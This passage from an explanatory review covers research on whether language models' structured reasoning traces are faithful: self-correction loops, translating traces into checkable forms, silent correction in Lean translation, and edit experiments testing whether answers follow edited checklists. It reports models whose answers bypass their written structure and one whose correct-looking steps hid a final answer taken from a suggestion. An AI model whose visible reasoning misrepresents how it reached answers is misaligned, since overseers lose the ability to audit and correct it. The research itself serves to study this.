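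Some of that advantage probably comes from extra attempts. On problems that took more than one round, Thought-ICS averaged 8.5 rounds and the prose version 4.3. Each extra attempt helps because the oracle stops the loop as soon as the model reaches the right answer, even by chance. This matters most for multiple-choice questions, since five random guesses at a four-option question would include the right option 76 per cent of the time. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 22 to 63 per cent on the multiple-choice GPQA, but only from 5 to 12 per cent on AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

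The eight points from better first answers are also hard to attribute to structure. The prompt for separate steps included two worked examples, while the prose prompt had none. Prose solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, while a structured solution could run to 100 steps of up to 500 tokens each. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model and the two GPT-OSS models had by far the largest gains on AIME, at 35 to 41 points. Models that write long solutions would lose the most from a tight limit, so at least part of this gain may come from the extra room to write.

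### When the model judges its own answers

Without the oracle, correction added only 1.3 points to the structured answers. Self-Refine, an older method in which a model criticizes its prose solution and then rewrites it from scratch, added 1.0 point. The system does outperform Self-Refine, as Samanta and colleagues claim, but nearly all of its lead existed before either method corrected anything.

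The weakest step was deciding whether to correct an answer. In a single check, the models flagged 68 per cent of wrong answers but also 33 per cent of right ones. The loop then spoiled 10.9 per cent of the initially right answers and fixed 6.2 per cent of the initially wrong ones. Requiring nine checks to agree that an answer was wrong meant fewer right answers were spoiled, but also fewer wrong ones were fixed.

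The researchers found that self-correction did the most harm when the model called its answer wrong but couldn't identify a bad step, or when it ran out of attempts without approving an answer. They added a rule that returns the first answer in both cases. Without this rule, average accuracy after self-correction was 51.5 per cent, lower than the accuracy of the models' first answers.

Models check their own work poorly partly because they tend to approve of their own reasoning. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to cancel this bias by having the model write a second, deliberately flawed continuation from the same point in its chain of reasoning, then choose which continuation follows better. Both come from the same model in the same style, so familiarity doesn't favor either one. If the model often prefers the flawed version, the original steps probably had little connection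 to one another.

How well models find and repair mistakes also depends on the task and their training. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found larger gains on tasks that need a lot of reasoning or have easily verified solutions, and little or no gain on other tasks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at checking answers when trained to do so.

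Current models are also far better at locating errors than the models used to test Thought-ICS. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked the errors in other models' wrong solutions without seeing the reference answers. A second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled errors and accepted 33 of the 42 proposed repairs. Confirmation by people would be stronger evidence. The study also didn't test the hardest part, recognizing that a solution is wrong, because the wrong solutions had already been identified with an answer key.

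### Translating a trace into a small formal language

Software can do some of the judging if the steps are precise enough. Natural Program (2023) had models write deductive steps that a verifier could test against each step's premises. Typed chain of thought (2025) borrowed from type theory, in which every object has a declared kind and a step is valid only if the kinds fit together. *VeryTrace*, presented at an ICML workshop in July 2026, has similar aims but is meant to work for a wide range of problems.

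The system starts with a trace in natural language, though not an entirely free one, since the prompt for its math problems asks for small numbered steps with their premises. A language model first reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. A second call then translates the trace into steps of four types. COMPUTE steps assign a value to a variable, ASSUME steps bring in something from the question, DEDUCE steps draw an inference, and CONCLUDE states the answer. In simplified notation, the pens problem would become:

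```
fact 1: boxes = 3     fact 2: pens_per_box = 12     fact 3: returned = 5

step 1  COMPUTE   delivered = boxes * pens_per_box   from facts 1, 2         gives 36
step 2  COMPUTE   left = delivered - returned        from step 1 and fact 3  gives 31
step 3  CONCLUDE  the shop has 31 pens left          from step 2
```

Each step has to list what it depends on, so software can reject a step that relies on a later one or on something that doesn't exist. The software also evaluates every formula and compares the result with the stated value. If step 1 gave 38 as its value, the check would fail at that step.

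Inferences in words need different treatment. A DEDUCE step must fit one of a few patterns, which the developers call deduction schemas. In modus ponens, for example, "if the robot faces east and turns left, it faces north" and "the robot faces east and turns left" give "the robot faces north". Other schemas join two claims or chain two equalities, and a loose fallback called direct deduction covers everything else. Software can confirm that a step has the required parts, but a language model judges whether the claim follows.

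Constraints come in two forms. Some must hold after every step, such as "the robot never enters cell (2, 3)", and others only at the end, such as "the robot reaches the target". Software tests those that the translator can write as formulas and a model judges the rest. A final audit asks whether the conclusion follows from the earlier claims. The trace is valid only if all four groups of checks pass:

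*V* = *V*(structure) ∧ *V*(constraints) ∧ *V*(steps) ∧ *V*(conclusion)

where ∧ means "and". This strict rule makes false alarms add up. If a model wrongly rejected 1 per cent of sound deductions, and its errors were independent, a sound trace with 20 deductions would fail about 18 per cent of the time.

When a check fails, the solver receives a report such as "step 12's computation yields 42, but the state declares 35" and writes a new trace. The system allows up to five rounds.

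### How much the checks contributed

The fairest results come from Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, because the same model did the solving, translating and auditing. The table gives its accuracy on AIME 2025, planning a robot's route around obstacles, and working out family relationships from short stories. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers questions about its own solution.

| Task | Chain of thought | Natural Program | Chain-of-Verification | Translation, checks and repair |
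|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 68.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Family relationships | 36.0% | 58.3% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The method produced 87 more successful plans out of 300 than plain chain of thought, which is impressive. On AIME it solved two more problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. On family relationships it did no better than Chain-of-Verification. Software handled only 3 per cent of the checks in the calculation category on that task, compared with 81 per cent on AIME.

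Weaker solvers also gained a lot. Llama 3.3 70B went from 8.7 to 36.3 per cent on planning. But Llama had help from a stronger Qwen model, which translated and audited its traces and supplied the error reports.

The developers also replaced the software checks with a model's judgments and left the rest of the system unchanged. Average planning success fell only from about 90 to 87 per cent, and the AIME score fell back to 25 out of 30. Most of the planning gain therefore didn't depend on mechanical checking. It may have come from the structured prompt, the model's audits or the chance to try again. The experiments had no control in which the solver made five more attempts without error reports, so they can't separate these possibilities.

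The system detected mistakes well in school math. It accepted 9.7 per cent of the flawed GSM8K solutions and rejected 11.4 per cent of the sound ones.

### Valid translations of invalid steps

These checks apply to the translation, not to the original trace. Suppose a solver writes "3 × 12 = 38" and the translator corrects the result to 36. The arithmetic check passes, and a reader of the report will think the solver's step was correct.

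*VeryTrace* guards against one version of this problem. The model that lists the facts and constraints doesn't see the trace, so the trace can't lead it to leave out a constraint. Combining the two stages lowered success on a planning test from 94.7 to 88.4 per cent. However, the translator in the second stage is instructed to add any further assumptions in the trace, so a solver's false assumption could enter the context that the auditor treats as given.

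The developers also had a language model score 400 translations from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the original. The average was 7.72 when the system's verdict on the trace was correct and 7.55 when it was incorrect. They conclude that translation quality is directly associated with verification performance, but a gap of 0.17 is weak support. The scores themselves are more worrying, because 7 to 8 on their scale means a mostly accurate translation with minor omissions or additions, and changing even one number in translation can hide an error.

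Researchers have studied the problem most closely in translation into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct math solutions and had a model write a subtly false version of each. Eight systems translated both versions, and a proof-finding program tried to prove or refute each translation. This exposes error induction, in which a system translates a valid step into a false formal statement, and silent correction, in which it translates an invalid step into a true one.

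All four specialized translators silently corrected a large share of the false steps. One false step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the translator declared *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. The same translator had correctly treated *x* as a real number in the original version of the step. Goedel, the specialized system that handled valid steps best, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2 and two other general-purpose models made such corrections much less often.

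Even this test can miss a bad translation, because a system that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid step into "0 = 1" would pass it every time. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) makes the same point about other checks that catch false statements but miss true statements that differ from the intended ones.

Strong current models still correct mistakes silently. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean confirmed the theorem, which is true, but did not check the argument the user had supplied.

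The same paper compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One lemma in the written version bounds a function by using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. The Lean proof establishes the theorem despite these differences. Bastounis and colleagues say that readers who want to rely on individual steps of the written proof still have to check them, though they don't say that the written proof is wrong.

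Silent correction is a particular problem in teaching, where students need to see their mistakes. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari et al., 2026) describes a system that checks undergraduates' handwritten or typed proofs by translating them into Lean. One design requirement is that the translator must not quietly repair a flawed argument. If it did, the student couldn't tell whether the system had understood and verified the original reasoning. When most steps in a proof are correct, a translator can repair the flawed ones and still have high average accuracy over all steps.

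There are several partial remedies. Guo and colleagues translate each formal step back into plain language and show it beside the student's own words, so the student can see what the system checked. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) goes further by translating the plain-language version into formal language again and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This test could miss an error in the first translation if the later translations reproduce it. *VERGE* (2026) compares translations from several models, which should catch a mistake made by only one model but not a correction that they all make.

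### What proof checkers add

When an argument can be translated faithfully into Lean, Lean's checks are much stronger than the mixed checks in *VeryTrace*. A language model in *VeryTrace* can accept a direct deduction without a rigorous check, but Lean uses a small trusted program called the kernel to test every inference, so fluent wording can't influence the result. A proof with a gap passes only if the gap is explicitly marked.

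Lean's strictness also makes it inconvenient. A Lean proof needs far more detail than people normally write, so a translator has to fill in missing steps, which gives it more opportunities to repair the argument. Formal validity can also be the wrong standard, since a formally valid solution may skip a step that a course instructor wanted to see.

Outside mathematics, the premises are the larger obstacle, because a proof checker can't determine whether, for example, a patient's notes support them. *VERGE* therefore sends logical claims to a solver and commonsense claims to a group of language models. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into formal logic but keeps the premises in plain language, where people can judge them. Traces that pass its checks reach the right answer more often than the model's traces overall.

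## If someone edits the structure, does the answer follow?

Checking that every step in a trace is sound doesn't show that the model used any of them. Testing that requires changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes to match. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov and colleagues did this with twelve models and four kinds of structure. The models' answers often agreed with the structures they had originally written, but much less reliably agreed with both the original and the edited versions.

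Part of that drop comes from how the researchers scored the test. On chemistry rubrics, the larger models' answers matched the structure about as well after an edit as before, and on table queries they matched it better after the edit. But on fact-checking and code traces, several models did give answers that contradicted the edited structure.

### Tasks with a fixed rule

If someone changes one sentence in a prose chain of thought, it is often unclear what the answer should now be. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also reports that such edits rarely matter, because a chain repeats itself enough for the model to recover. Somov and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from the structure. Every edit then implies exactly one correct answer, and a program can check whether the model gave it.

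| Dataset | What the model receives | Structure it writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A college chemistry question, a student's response and a list of rubric items | True or false for each item | A grade equal to the number of items marked true |
| AVeriTeC | A claim, with sub-questions and an explanation for each | True or false for each sub-question | Supported or refuted |
| TabFact | A table and a statement about it | A query in a small formal language | The result of running the query |
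| CRUXEval | A short Python function and an input | The values of the variables at each line | The value that the function returns |

For the statement that only one team scored more than 50 points, a TabFact query would look like this:

`only{filter_greater{all_rows; points; 50}}=True`

It selects the rows with more than 50 points and tests whether there is exactly one.

For chemistry, the instructions define the grade as the number of items marked true. For fact-checking, the model is told to give a verdict "based on the filled checklist" but not how to combine the entries, so it has to infer the rule from the examples in the prompt. This matters for the results because a model can fail to follow a checklist just by misunderstanding the rule.

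The researchers chose twelve models with openly available weights because the test involves writing part of a model's reply for it, which most commercial services don't allow. Six are Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and the others are three Llama models, two Falcon models and one Gemma model. The researchers switched off Qwen3's mode for reasoning at length before it replies, so the structure was the only written working between the question and the answer.

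### Changing one line of a rubric

One RiceChem question gives the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from a silicon atom. It asks why each takes more energy than the one before, and what explains the relative sizes of the three values. (The fifth takes nearly four times as much as the fourth because it comes from an inner shell.) The rubric has eight items.

Given a good response to grade, Qwen3-8B marked seven checklist items true and gave a grade of 7, which was correct. The researchers then changed one item, "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy", from true to false. They showed the model the same question and response again, followed by the altered checklist as if the model had just written it. The text ended after the label for the final grade, so the model only had to supply a number. It wrote 6, the number of items still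 marked true.

This kind of edit introduces an error into a correct structure. When the model's own structure is wrong, the researchers instead replace it with the correct one from the dataset. For a weaker response to the same question, Qwen3-8B marked four items true, though only two were, and gave a grade of 6. After the researchers corrected the structure, the model gave a grade of 2.

| Checklist | Items marked true | Grade the model gave |
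|---|---|---|
| Good response, model's own checklist | 7 | 7 |
| Good response, one item changed to false | 6 | 6 |
| Weak response, model's own checklist | 4 | 6 |
| Weak response, corrected checklist | 2 | 2 |

According to the paper's appendix, the weak response's original checklist supports a grade of 6, which appears to be a miscount. The model had miscounted its own checklist, which affects how the case is scored.

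### The self-consistency score and the strong score

Let *m* be the structure that the model wrote, *y* the answer it gave, and *C*(*m*) the answer that the rule computes from the structure. After the edit, the structure is *m*′ and the model's new answer is *y*′. Somov and colleagues use two main scores:

- **Self-consistency** is the share of cases in which *y* = *C*(*m*). It measures whether the model's answer agreed with its own structure.
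- **The strong score** is the share of cases in which *y* = *C*(*m*) and *y*′ = *C*(*m*′). It requires agreement both before and after the edit.

They treat the difference between self-consistency and the strong score as a measure of unfaithfulness. A model whose answers just happen to agree with its structures should score high on self-consistency and low on the strong score.

The good chemistry response passes both tests, while the weak one fails both because its original grade did not match its checklist, even though the model followed the correction exactly. The strong score therefore penalizes a model for a miscount it made before any edit.

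Neither score measures whether the answer is right. A model can misjudge half of a rubric and still be perfectly self-consistent if it adds up its own marks correctly. On the chemistry task, the twelve models averaged 0.63 for self-consistency but gave the correct grade only 28 per cent of the time.

### What the models did

The table below gives the scores of seven models with the standard instructions. In each cell, self-consistency comes first and the strong score second.

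| Model | Chemistry rubrics | Fact-checking | Table queries | Code traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 / 0.17 | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.48 / 0.16 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.22 |
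| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.15 |

Averaged over all twelve models, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.46 on chemistry and from 0.70 to 0.46 on fact-checking. The most striking result is for Qwen3-235B on code traces. Its answers agreed with the trace at a rate of 0.74 before editing and only 0.16 after. (The paper's prose gives some different figures, including a gap of 0.63 for Qwen3-8B on fact-checking. The scores in its tables imply a gap of 0.41.)

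Some of the lowest scores probably have little to do with whether models use their structures. Llama-3.2 3B, which is not in the table above, scored zero for self-consistency on table queries and also zero for accuracy. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time, so the model must have failed to produce output that the software could score.

Something similar seems to have happened to Qwen3-235B on fact-checking. Its accuracy fell from 40 per cent with the standard instructions to 4 per cent with more detailed ones and zero with the most insistent ones. If all its verdicts had been valid, zero accuracy would mean it chose the wrong one every time. Its strong score of 0.10 on that task is therefore poor evidence that it ignored the checklist.

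### What careless slips can explain

Suppose a model always works out its answer from the structure but makes mistakes, so that its answer matches the structure 70 per cent of the time. Editing makes no difference to how often it slips, and its slips before and after the edit are independent. Its self-consistency would be 0.70, and its strong score would be

0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49

This model never bypasses the structure, but it has a gap of 0.21. Any model that matches the structure with probability *p* each time has a gap of *p* − *p*², which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. Many of the gaps in the table are 0.25 or smaller.

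The paper's appendix also reports agreement before and after the edit, which is a more informative comparison. On chemistry, Qwen3-8B went from 0.63 before to 0.71 after, so it followed the edited checklists better than its own, yet it still has a gap of 0.11. Qwen3-235B scored 0.83 both times and has a gap of 0.13. Slips alone can account for both gaps.

They can't account for everything on the chemistry task. Agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.74 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.58 to 0.36 for Gemma-2 2B. But for the four models with at least 14 billion parameters, it changed by between −5 and +7 points, which is little evidence of bypassing.

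On table queries, agreement mostly rose, from 0.29 to 0.59 for Qwen3-4B, from 0.47 to 0.64 for Llama-3.1 70B and from 0.66 to 0.77 for Qwen3-235B. This is probably because the models often wrote queries that were malformed or that they couldn't evaluate, and the replacements were better. The gap between the two main scores on this task is therefore very weak evidence of whether the models used the queries.

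The results on fact-checking are different. Qwen3-8B agreed with its checklist at a rate of 0.72 before editing and 0.41 after. If its rate of slips had stayed at 28 per cent, the two sets of slips would have covered at most 56 per cent of cases, and its strong score would have been at least 0.44, but it was 0.31. Qwen3-14B's agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.57, and its strong score was 0.46, far below the minimum of 0.72 that an unchanged slip rate would allow.

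The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.48 for Qwen3-235B on code traces, but the model scored 0.15. In these cases, the edit itself made the answer less likely to match the structure. This didn't happen with every model, as Falcon-3 3B's answers agreed with the fact-checking checklist at a rate of 0.85 both before and after the edit.

The fact-checking task may explain why so many models seemed self-consistent at first. The explanations that come with the sub-questions contain the evidence for both the checklist and the verdict, so a model can fill in the checklist from the explanations and then use them again to judge the claim. The checklist and verdict will usually agree because they have the same source. When someone changes only the checklist, the verdict no longer matches it.

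The accuracy figures support this reading. Eleven of the models also did the fact-checking task without a checklist, and they averaged 82 per cent, compared with 61 per cent when they had to fill one in. The models were clearly good at reaching a verdict directly.

Even so, a model that missed an edit may have tried to apply the rule and failed, rather than bypassing the checklist. In a separate experiment, Somov and colleagues had software apply the rule, and most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from the difficulty of applying the rule.

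### Planted errors and corrections

Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to supervise a model through its structure. A doctor who changes an item on a diagnostic checklist, for example, is trying to correct the diagnosis, and the model is less likely to follow that kind of edit.

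One possible explanation is that the model misread the student's response when it filled in the rubric and, because it still sees that response when it gives the new grade, misreads it again. But this can't fully explain the result, because if seeing the same response makes the model more likely to return to its original grade, that should also happen when the original grade was right, making the model less likely to follow planted errors.

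The two kinds of edit also differ in size. A planted error can change a single entry, as in the chemistry example, where the grade moved from 7 to 6. A correction replaces the whole structure with the right one, which may change several entries at once. For the weak chemistry response, it changed two items, and the model had to move its grade from 6 to 2.

The best-supported explanation is that the two kinds of edit were made on different problems. Somov and colleagues planted errors only in structures the model had got right, and corrected only those it had got wrong. The second group will contain more hard problems, on which a model is also more likely to misapply the rule.

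Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how much this can matter. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, replaced one step with a new value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)", and had a program compute the new answer. They made the same kind of edit whether or not the model had solved the original problem.

GLM-5.3 gave the right new answer for 58 per cent of the problems it had solved and 43 per cent of those it had not, although the type of edit was the same for both groups. It was right after 92 per cent of edits to problems with one editable operation, but after 32 per cent of edits to problems with seven. The number of operations statistically accounted for about 43 per cent of the 15-point gap between solved and unsolved problems, and the rest is unexplained.

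Pan and Pan edited the problem, not the model's trace, so their figures don't directly apply to edited traces. But they make it likely that some of the asymmetry comes from harder problems. A fairer test would also change wrong structures into different wrong ones. If models followed those edits as rarely as they follow corrections, problem difficulty would be the better explanation.

### Following an edit does not show that the structure was needed

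Qwen3-8B's change of grade from 7 to 6 shows that a checklist can influence its answer, but not that the checklist produced the 7. The model might have reached that grade directly from the student's response and relied on the checklist only when the two disagreed.

In *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), models write a "preplan" that identifies what a math problem calls for before they plan and carry out a solution. When the researchers replaced the preplan with one from a different problem, Qwen3-4B's accuracy, measured by a majority vote over 16 attempts, fell from 97.2 to 46.8 per cent. With an empty placeholder, it fell only to 94.2 per cent. The older Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.8 per cent with its own preplan, 27.8 with the wrong one and 80.2 with the placeholder.

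The paper takes the collapse as proof that the preplan "is genuinely used". The preplan certainly affects the model's answers and can make them much worse. But the model did almost as well with no useful preplan, so the original preplan can't have contributed much to most of its right answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found a similar pattern in prose reasoning. Deleting the reasoning seldom changed the answer, but replacing it with wrong reasoning changed it more often.

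Whether or not an edit changes the answer, it therefore leaves unclear how the model reached its original answer. Removing the structure as well as editing it would help show whether the model needed it. Somov and colleagues had most of their models also answer without any structure. On chemistry, those eleven models averaged 27 per cent accuracy both with and without the checklist. Edits to the checklist influenced the models' grades, but having the checklist hadn't made those grades more accurate on average.

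### Why a better solver may depend less on the trace

Larger models were not better at following edits to code traces. Somov and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were among the worst at following planted errors, well below much smaller Llama and Falcon models. Falcon-3 3B's rate of agreement with the trace was 0.42 before editing and 0.41 after, while the rate for the far more capable Qwen3-235B fell from 0.74 to 0.16.

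The appendix gives a simple function that shows how this can happen:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

In a correct trace of the call `f(3)`, *y* is 4 and the function returns 8. The researchers change *y* to 7 in the trace, which implies a return value of 14. However, the function is still in the prompt, so a model that can work it out internally can still get the correct result, 8. A model that can't do this has to use the 7 or guess.

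This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model needs written steps only for reasoning too long to do internally. The better a model is at a task, the less it needs the trace, so it can score high on accuracy but low on following edits. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reports a related contrast from a small audit of a GPT-4o agent's prose reasoning. The agent's answers stayed the same despite a contradictory first step far more often on general knowledge and science than on math.

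The stronger model may have detected that three plus one is not seven, so its behavior isn't obviously bad. The standard instructions include no warning that someone might alter the trace. The model also could not flag the error, because the researchers' text ended at the label for the final answer and left room only for a value.

Whether the model should follow an edit depends on what the user wants from the trace. A user who wants to explore a hypothetical case or impose a decision needs the model to accept the edit, while one who worries about corrupted records may prefer a model that refuses. Letting the model report a conflict before it answers would help, and would also let researchers distinguish cases where the model deliberately corrected the edit from cases where the trace had no influence on the answer.

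Corrections are easier to judge, because a model that keeps its wrong answer after a person supplies the right value hasn't corrected anyone's mistake. The weaker response to corrections is therefore the more worrying result, even if hard problems explain some of it.

### Stronger instructions

If models resist edits because they mistake the edits for errors, telling them about the edits should help. Somov and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. In the first, they warned the model that the structure might have been altered and told it to follow the structure wherever it conflicted with the original context. In the second, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", told the model to follow it even against common sense, and said the model would be judged only on compliance.

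Average gains were small. On chemistry, the strong score rose from 0.46 to 0.48 with either addition. On fact-checking, it rose from 0.46 to 0.49 with the first addition and to 0.51 with the second. On table queries, most models' scores hardly changed.

The averages combine large gains for some models with large drops for others. With the most insistent wording, Qwen3-32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 on fact-checking, Qwen3-14B from 0.46 to 0.65 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. These models could apparently follow the checklist quite well once the prompt made clear that it took priority, so their earlier failure to follow it was partly a reasonable response to an unexplained contradiction. But Qwen3-8B fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on the same task. On chemistry, Qwen3-235B rose from 0.70 to 0.86, while Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

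The instructions also lowered average accuracy on fact-checking, from 59 per cent with the standard prompt to 54 with the first addition and 51 with the second. Much of that drop came from Qwen3-235B, whose output on this task became largely unusable. Even so, a developer would have to test the wording on each model and task before relying on it.

### Training models to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also trained two models with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, which contained an edited structure. The preferred reply gave the answer that the edit implied, and the rejected one kept the original answer.

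For a prompt *x*, let *r* be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write the preferred reply than the rejected one. Training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(β(*r* − *r*₀))

where *r*₀ is the same quantity for the model before training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the faithful reply more than it did at the start.

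The table shows the strong scores before and after this training. The later figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1 8B, before | Llama-3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubrics | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Table queries | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Code traces | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

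The gain for Qwen3-8B on chemistry is large, but most of the other gains are modest. The result for Llama on code traces is uncertain because its runs had a standard deviation of 0.14. The researchers traced that variation mainly to problems with the output format.

Fact-checking shows most clearly that accuracy and self-consistency can rise without the model's verdicts following the checklist more closely. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this task from 63 to 92 per cent and its self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, but its strong score did not improve. Since at most 7 per cent of cases failed the test before the edit, the model's verdict could have matched the edited checklist in at most about 36 per cent of cases.

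The training may have strengthened the direct route from the evidence to the verdict more than the route through the checklist. Whatever the cause, a model can become more accurate and more self-consistent without becoming easier to steer by editing the checklist.

Where the training does work, the score becomes harder to interpret. A model that has practiced obeying edited checklists will do well on a test with edited checklists. It may still take its answer directly from the question when nobody has edited anything, because the training rewards it only for what it does after an edit. A high score may be enough for a developer who wants people to be able to override the model, but it is weaker evidence for an auditor who wants to know where an ordinary answer came from.

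### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a direct replication on the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest test, by Pan and Pan, used several recent models but edited the problems themselves. It confirms that the strong score can mislead. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5 per cent of the original arithmetic problems and 50.7 per cent of the edited ones, so the edits hardly changed its overall score. But it got both versions right only 29.9 per cent of the time, about 22 points below its score on the original problems.

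On logic circuits, GLM-5.3 was right 99.5 per cent of the time both before and after the edit. A model that rarely makes mistakes on a task and has no competing source for the answer seems to use a changed value reliably.

The results for two other models are less reassuring. Qwen3.8-Max solved all 20 of its original arithmetic problems but only 12 of the edited versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved all 17 originals that it answered in a usable form but only nine after the edit. Neither model got any of these originals wrong, so an unchanged rate of slips can't explain the drop. The samples are very small, though, and Pan and Pan included these two models only as a check on their method.

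The problems they used also included a suggested answer, which they left unchanged when they edited a step. A model that relied on this suggestion would have looked capable before the edit and failed afterward. Their detector found no use of the suggestion in the main runs, but it couldn't detect when a model used a correct suggestion without mentioning it.

Clear cases appeared only when models were told outright to rely on the suggested value. DeepSeek V4 Pro then adopted a wrong value in all 12 problems that could reveal this, while GLM-5.2 did so in none of five. In one case, a model worked out the correct value in its steps but put the suggested value in its final answer, so its trace would have passed a check of the steps.

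A replication of the original test would also have to account for reasoning modes, which Somov and colleagues switched off but many current systems use by default. In such a mode, a model can reach a verdict before it starts the checklist. To test whether that earlier reasoning makes the verdict less likely to change when the checklist is edited, researchers would have to run the same cases with the mode on and off. They would also have to decide whether the model may see its earlier reasoning after the edit.

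## Does computing the answer from the structure make it faithful?

When a model writes both a checklist and a verdict, the verdict may not depend on the checklist. If ordinary software computes the answer from the structure instead, the answer has to follow from the structure, and the software uses any edits to the structure. But this guarantee covers only the last step. The model still produces the structure, and it may have reached an answer before doing so.

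### Letting an interpreter do the arithmetic

Early work on execution was mostly about accuracy. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, pointed out that a model that gets each addition right 90 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 50 additions without a mistake. They had the model write a short Python program with descriptive variable names, which a Python interpreter then ran. For the pens problem, the program might be:

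```
boxes = 3
pens_per_box = 12
returned = 5
delivered = boxes * pens_per_box
ans = delivered - returned
```

Every number that the model writes here comes from the question. The interpreter supplies the 36 and the 31.

With Codex, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1 per cent with a chain of thought to 71.6 per cent. On FinQA, which has questions about company finances with numbers in the millions, accuracy rose from 40.4 to 64.5 per cent. *PAL*, from the same month, reports a similar gain on GSM8K and a much larger one on a version with numbers of up to seven digits, where programs scored 61.2 per cent and prose reasoning 23.1. In 16 of 25 cases examined, the prose reasoning was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the model had usually kept the same plan and got the arithmetic wrong.

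Lyu and colleagues aimed instead to guarantee that the explanation matched the answer. In the translation stage of their method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the model turns the question into a program. In the solving stage, software runs the program. They used Python for math, a logic language called Datalog for some factual questions, and a planning language for household robot tasks.

They also tested what happened when the model wrote the program and then gave the answer itself. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3 to 21.5 per cent, so the model could write the right calculation without being able to carry it out. Codex scored 19.6 per cent when it answered directly with no working, which means that writing a program without running it added only 1.9 points.

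The guarantee holds only if the software produces the final answer. For multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues passed the program's result back to the model, which picked the closest option. In one case, the program found that two trains would meet after 2.05 hours, and the model had to convert that into a time of day. At that step, the model can ignore the program's result, just as it can ignore a checklist.

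### What a program leaves unexplained

An interpreter *E* runs the program *P* to produce the answer *A*, so *A* = *E*(*P*). *P* fully determines *A*, and the question adds no further information about it. Changing what *P* computes changes *A*. Execution therefore meets Jia and colleagues' three conditions for faithfulness, since the trace is sufficient, complete and necessary.

The one-line program `print(31)` also meets these conditions. A reader can see exactly where the answer came from, but not why it is 31. A longer program can have the same fault if the model recalled the answer to a familiar puzzle and then wrote a calculation that leads to it.

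Even when the answer is computed by running a program, the program may leave out the interesting part of the reasoning. One example in *PAL* asks how many vegetables someone has, given a list that includes a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower and three fridges. The program lists only the vegetables, with their quantities, and Python adds them up to get 7. The model has already picked out which items are vegetables, which was the only hard part of the question for a computer.

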